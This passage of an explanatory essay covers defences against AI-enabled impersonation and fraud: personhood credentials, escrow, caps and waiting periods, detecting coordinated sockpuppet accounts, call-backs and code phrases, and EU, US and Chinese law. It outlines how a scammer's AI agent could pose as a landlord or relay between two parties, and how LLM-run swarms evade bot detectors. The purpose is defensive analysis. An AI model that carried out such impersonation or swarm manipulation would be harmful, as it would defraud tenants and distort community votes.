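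Sam Altman has the most obvious conflict of interest, since he runs OpenAI and co-founded World. The better AI becomes at passing for human, the more valuable World's product is likely to be. Some of Adler's co-authors on the personhood credentials proposal also worked for companies that build AI, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

This gives websites and governments a reason to insist on independent tests of World's accuracy and privacy, and to avoid rules that only World can satisfy. It does not refute the case for credentials, and it is not evidence that OpenAI has made impersonation easier to help World. OpenAI has closed scammers' accounts and published reports about them.

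Platforms could gain power even if nobody adopted human anchors. Zafar and colleagues prefer to limit what any account can do, whoever is behind it. They concede that this would make platforms more like regulators, and they don't know how democratic societies would hold the platforms to account.

### What do users want?

In a 2025 study, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and the European Union about personhood credentials. Participants' preferences depended on who would issue the credential and what evidence the issuer would require. When asked to help design a system, they suggested expiring credentials, repeated biometric checks and government supervision of the issuers.

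Some of these suggestions would worry the critics. Repeated biometric checks make credentials harder to sell, but they also give the issuer more chances to collect sensitive data. Government supervision might reassure someone who distrusts technology companies but alarm a dissident. The study had only 23 participants, so it can show that people hold such views but not how common they are. People may also feel differently about a real scanner than about a design described in an interview.

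World's enrolment figures don't settle the question either, because it paid many people to enrol. Its Spanish pilot might have shown more clearly how many would enrol without cryptocurrency, although it would still have offered them other rewards.

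## What can limit the harm without knowing who is there?

Some people will never have a human anchor, and some of those who have one will cheat. Zafar and colleagues therefore propose that websites judge each action, such as a payment or an advert, mainly by the harm it could do, and treat the account holder's identity as one weak piece of evidence. This would reverse the usual order, in which websites check people when they open an account and then watch for odd behaviour as a second line of defence.

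A rental website might notice that fifty accounts have posted nearly identical adverts and that their deals always stop once a tenant has paid a deposit. It could delay the adverts or restrict the payments without deciding whether any of the landlords is real.

Other frauds look exactly like honest business. Zafar and colleagues propose containing these with limits that apply to everybody, so that even a fraudster who deceives perfectly can't take much.

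### One deposit, four limits

Suppose Rosa advertises the flat above the bakery with a $900 deposit, and a student called Sam wants to rent it. A swindler's AI agent might invent a landlord, post its own advert with Rosa's photographs and ask Sam for the deposit. Or it might act as a hidden go-between, called the Infinite Impostor, posing as Rosa to Sam and as Sam to Rosa so that the deposit goes to the swindler.

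With escrow, Sam pays the website, which holds the $900 until something happens offline, such as the handover of the keys. The invented landlord has no keys, so Sam gets his money back. Escrow is less certain to stop the go-between, because Rosa is real and does have the keys. She might refuse to hand them over until her deposit arrived, which would expose the fraud. The website could also check the person being paid against the official property register. Zafar and colleagues mention registry checks as one way to confirm a deal, but a website that does this is checking identity again, though only the landlord's.

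A platform can also grant privileges slowly. A new account might have to complete several small deals over three months before it could take deposits. The swindler could no longer open an account in the morning and collect money in the afternoon. A patient swindler could prepare a hundred accounts at once, but would earn nothing from them in the meantime. This limit does little against the go-between, which exploits trust that Rosa has already earned.

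A cap works against both frauds. If the website let Sam pay at most $300 before moving in, he could lose no more than that, however convincing the AI was. But a thousand students could still lose $300,000 between them. Rental fraud has different costs from phishing, but if its smallest profitable payoff were near the $11 in Heiding and colleagues' model, a cap low enough to deter it would rule out deposits. Escrow could do more, because it reduces the chance that the swindler gets paid. If it returned the money to 99% of victims, the smallest profitable payoff in that model would rise to about $1,100, which is more than Sam's deposit.

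The last limit is a waiting period. If the payment takes three days to go through, Sam has time to visit the bakery and ask Rosa about the flat. A better AI can't shorten the delay. But the delay only helps if Sam uses it to check, and he has little reason to if he believes he is already talking to Rosa.

| Limit | Invented landlord | Hidden go-between | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Sam gets his money back | Helps if Rosa or the website checks who is being paid | Rosa waits for her deposit |
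| Slow growth of privileges | Each new account needs months of preparation | Little help | New landlords can't take deposits at first |
| $300 cap | Sam loses at most $300 | Sam loses at most $300 | Rosa has less protection if a tenant backs out |
| Three-day wait | Sam can visit the flat | Helps if Sam or Rosa contacts the other directly | People who need a home quickly have to wait |

These limits cover only payments that go through the website. The Klub Romantis scammers moved their targets to Telegram, and a swindler could persuade Sam to pay by bank transfer. Escrow also can't recover a copy of his passport. Zafar and colleagues suggest capping how much people disclose in one session, but a thief may need only the passport.

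The delays also fall mostly on honest people. Suppose 1,000 tenants each pay a $900 deposit, and ten of them pay it to scammers. If a three-day wait prevents half of these frauds, it saves $4,500. The other 990 tenants wait a total of 2,970 days, so the savings come to about $1.50 for each day they wait. The delay may be worth it for someone who is moving next month, but not for someone who needs a place to sleep tonight.

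Zafar and colleagues admit they don't know when such drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. They compare the problem to airport security, whose value people still dispute after decades. Prevented frauds are also hard to count. A website could get some evidence by applying the wait to a random half of its users and comparing their losses with the other half's.

### Looking for accounts that act together

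Limits on payments don't help the Mill Street moderators keep the developer's sixty accounts out of a vote, but the moderators could look for signs that the accounts belong together. This would spare them from deciding whether anyone's posts were true. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to look for such signs continuously, with public audits.

*TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated activity on Telegram, describes a general method by Pacheco and colleagues. Software builds a network of accounts and connects any two that behave more alike than chance would explain, for example by sharing the same links, using the same hashtags or posting at almost the same moment. Investigators then look closely at any dense cluster.

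Suppose the forum has 100 articles, and each of its 400 members comments on ten of them at random. On average, two members will have commented on one article in common. The chance that a given pair shares seven or more is less than one in a million. The 400 members form 79,800 pairs, so probably no pair on the whole forum would share that many. If the developer's sixty accounts all comment on the same seven articles, they are almost certainly not choosing at random.

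But real people don't choose at random either. If seven of the articles are about Mill Street, Rosa's customers may comment on all seven, possibly within an hour of the council announcing the vote. They would look much like the developer's sockpuppets to the software.

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found the same problem on Twitter. Its detector wrongly flagged legitimate groups whose members acted together in several ways, and people responding to news events. The detector also needs a record of normal behaviour to compare accounts with. Zafar and colleagues point out that a platform has to take this record from its own users, some of whom may already be fake.

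AI agents that vary their behaviour are harder to detect. *TeleTwin* cites an experiment called BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate on a simulated network run by language models. That experiment tested detectors of individual bots, and detectors of coordination may lose less accuracy. Zafar and colleagues argue that imitating one person is much easier than imitating the differences among thousands of people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues still expect swarms to learn the patterns of real grassroots movements, and they see detection as a way to make manipulation more expensive rather than to end it.

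Some campaigns may be visible only when accounts are examined together. In simulated debates described in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), each AI message looked ordinary by itself, but adding 80 AI agents raised the share of participants opposed to capitalism by 33.2% and the share opposed to abortion by 12.5%. The participants were also AI models, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to how real people would respond.

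The harm from a false alarm depends on what moderators do next. If they delete the whole cluster, Rosa's customers lose their say about a street they use every day. If they only slow the accounts down while they investigate, a mistake is easier to correct. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, have a process for correcting errors, and give independent researchers access to data.

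Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest letting users see warnings on suspicious posts, but note that a swarm could send false reports to get its opponents labelled. Governments could also abuse detection rules to punish platforms selectively, so the researchers would enforce the rules through commercial penalties, such as removal from app stores or advertising markets. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide which platforms had broken the rules.

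### Calling back and agreeing a phrase

People who know each other can make checks that a platform can't. The simplest is to hang up and call back. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends using contact details saved beforehand, not a number or link from the suspicious conversation. The FBI has warned of criminals who pose as its staff and set up fake websites, so a link from the caller may also be part of the fraud.

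Caller ID doesn't prove who is calling either. In the small experiment with cloned voices, the scam call appeared to come from the friend's own number. But if the listener had hung up and dialled that number, the real friend would have answered. Sam could expose the go-between in the same way, by calling the number painted on the bakery's door.

For large payments, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that two people approve the transfer, each after checking independently. This might have saved Arup, where the employee saw several apparent colleagues, all on the same fake video call. The reasoning is that deceiving two people separately takes more effort than deceiving one. That is plausible, although AI may also make the second deception easier.

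Families can also agree on a secret word or phrase. ALTA's *FBI Warns Generative AI Used for Financial Fraud* (2024) reports that the FBI recommended this in December 2024. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) quotes similar advice from a marketing professor, who says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* describes a man in Hong Kong who lost about $1.27 million to criminals imitating his father in AI voice notes on WhatsApp, a fraud that a call to his father might have exposed.

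There is little evidence that agreed phrases work. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a residence in the northeastern United States. Many had already agreed on code words with their families. One woman had instead stopped a scam caller who claimed to be her grandson by saying that she had three and asking which one he was, at which point he hung up.

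This shows that a question can defeat a careless scammer, but not how often it would defeat an AI agent that had studied the family. The participants also saw that they would think to ask only if they were already suspicious, and better voice clones make suspicion less likely. Some worried about what to do if they couldn't reach a relative. Others had followed advice to ignore unknown callers and missed urgent medical messages.

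An agreed phrase is also weaker than a call-back against a go-between, which can pass the question to the real person and return the answer. And most scams don't involve someone posing as a relative. In a poll reported in AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 21% of Americans aged 60 or older who had encountered scam attempts said that some involved a person pretending to be a friend or relative, compared with 6% of those under 30. Still, a phrase is free and requires no scanner or registry, so families have little to lose by agreeing on one.

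### What does the law require?

In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* has prohibited people from posing as businesses, government bodies or their representatives since 1 April 2024. Such impersonation was already illegal, but the rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties and compensation for victims. It would cover someone who posed as Rosa's bakery to collect payments, but not someone who posed as her nephew in trouble. Other fraud laws could still apply to the person posing as her nephew.

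In early 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to penalise companies, including AI companies, that supply tools when they know or have reason to know that someone is using them for harmful impersonation. The US still had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act focuses on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to design them to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where this is obvious from the context. The EU has postponed other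 parts of the Act, but not this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Providers must also mark AI-generated material in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. People and organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it.

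If Mill Street were in the EU, the AI Act might require the developer to label Tom Berg's posts as AI-generated, though the developer could perhaps avoid this by reading and approving each one. Even with an honest label, the neighbours would not learn who was behind Tom, because the Act's notice only has to disclose that they are dealing with AI.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and has drafted rules that would ban the use of virtual humans to get past identity checks. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent could meet the EU's requirements and still break China's. Scammers will ignore both sets of labeling rules, but an honest company with customers in both places may need two labeling systems to comply.

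### Offenders abroad

Breaking the EU's disclosure rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Such fines give AI companies with European customers a strong reason to comply, wherever they are based, but do little to deter scammers working from a guarded compound in Cambodia.

Police can reach some offenders in countries that cooperate. LaRubbio and colleagues cite a 2025 NPR report that authorities had charged dozens of Canadians with scamming American grandparents out of $21 million. European agencies helped close the Latvian service that rented out phone numbers. But North Korea won't arrest the remote workers who earn money for its weapons programmes, and China is unlikely to prosecute its own police for harassing critics abroad.

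Governments can still act against companies in their jurisdiction that offenders depend on, such as platforms, banks and AI providers. The FTC's question about suppliers matters because a scammer elsewhere may rely on a supplier in California. This approach is limited because offenders can run downloaded AI models on their own machines. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also propose an international network of researchers and institutions that would publish verified reports on influence campaigns. National regulators could use these reports as evidence for economic sanctions, which can make a campaign more expensive even when nobody can arrest its organisers.

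### How do these measures compare with human anchors?

| Measure | Works best against | Does little against | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow, caps and waiting periods | Theft through a website's own payment system | Sockpuppets, and payments made elsewhere | Everyone who pays, especially people in a hurry |
| Slow growth of privileges | New accounts opened for quick fraud | Stolen or long-established accounts | Newcomers |
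| Coordination detection | Large groups of similar accounts | A single impostor | Members of real movements |
| Call-backs and agreed phrases | Impersonation of someone the target knows | Invented strangers | People who can't easily reach the other person |
| Disclosure law | Companies that would otherwise hide their AI | Criminals beyond the law's reach | Honest AI providers |
| Human anchor | One person with many accounts | Real people who lie or lend their credentials | People who can't enrol |

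A human anchor burdens honest people mainly when they enrol and renew, while damage limits burden them every time they act. Someone who makes one large payment a year may prefer a three-day wait to an eye scan, but a shopkeeper who makes fifty a day might prefer the scan.

A human anchor also burdens people less evenly than a waiting period does. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and partially sighted people, describes participants who found checks based on faces and images inaccessible. One feared that the alternative, voice checks, were the easiest for AI to defeat. Another participant's family had agreed on code words after hearing about fake emergency calls. A waiting period would delay these people as much as anyone else, but it wouldn't shut them out.

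Unlike Zafar and colleagues, Ayers argues in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it. Ayers runs Socure, an identity-checking company, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Ayers also wants services to keep monitoring what an agent does after they have identified its owner, and Zafar and colleagues would still use identity as weak evidence. They disagree mainly about whether checking identity or monitoring behaviour should come first.

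Some limits need to be combined with personhood credentials. If the rental website let each landlord's account hold at most $2,000 in deposits from tenants who hadn't yet moved in, a swindler with sixty accounts could hold $120,000. If the limit applied to each personhood credential instead, the swindler would need sixty people's credentials to hold as much. The website could still admit landlords without a credential, but it would have to give them a much lower limit or make them wait longer, because it couldn't tell whether sixty accounts belonged to sixty landlords or one.
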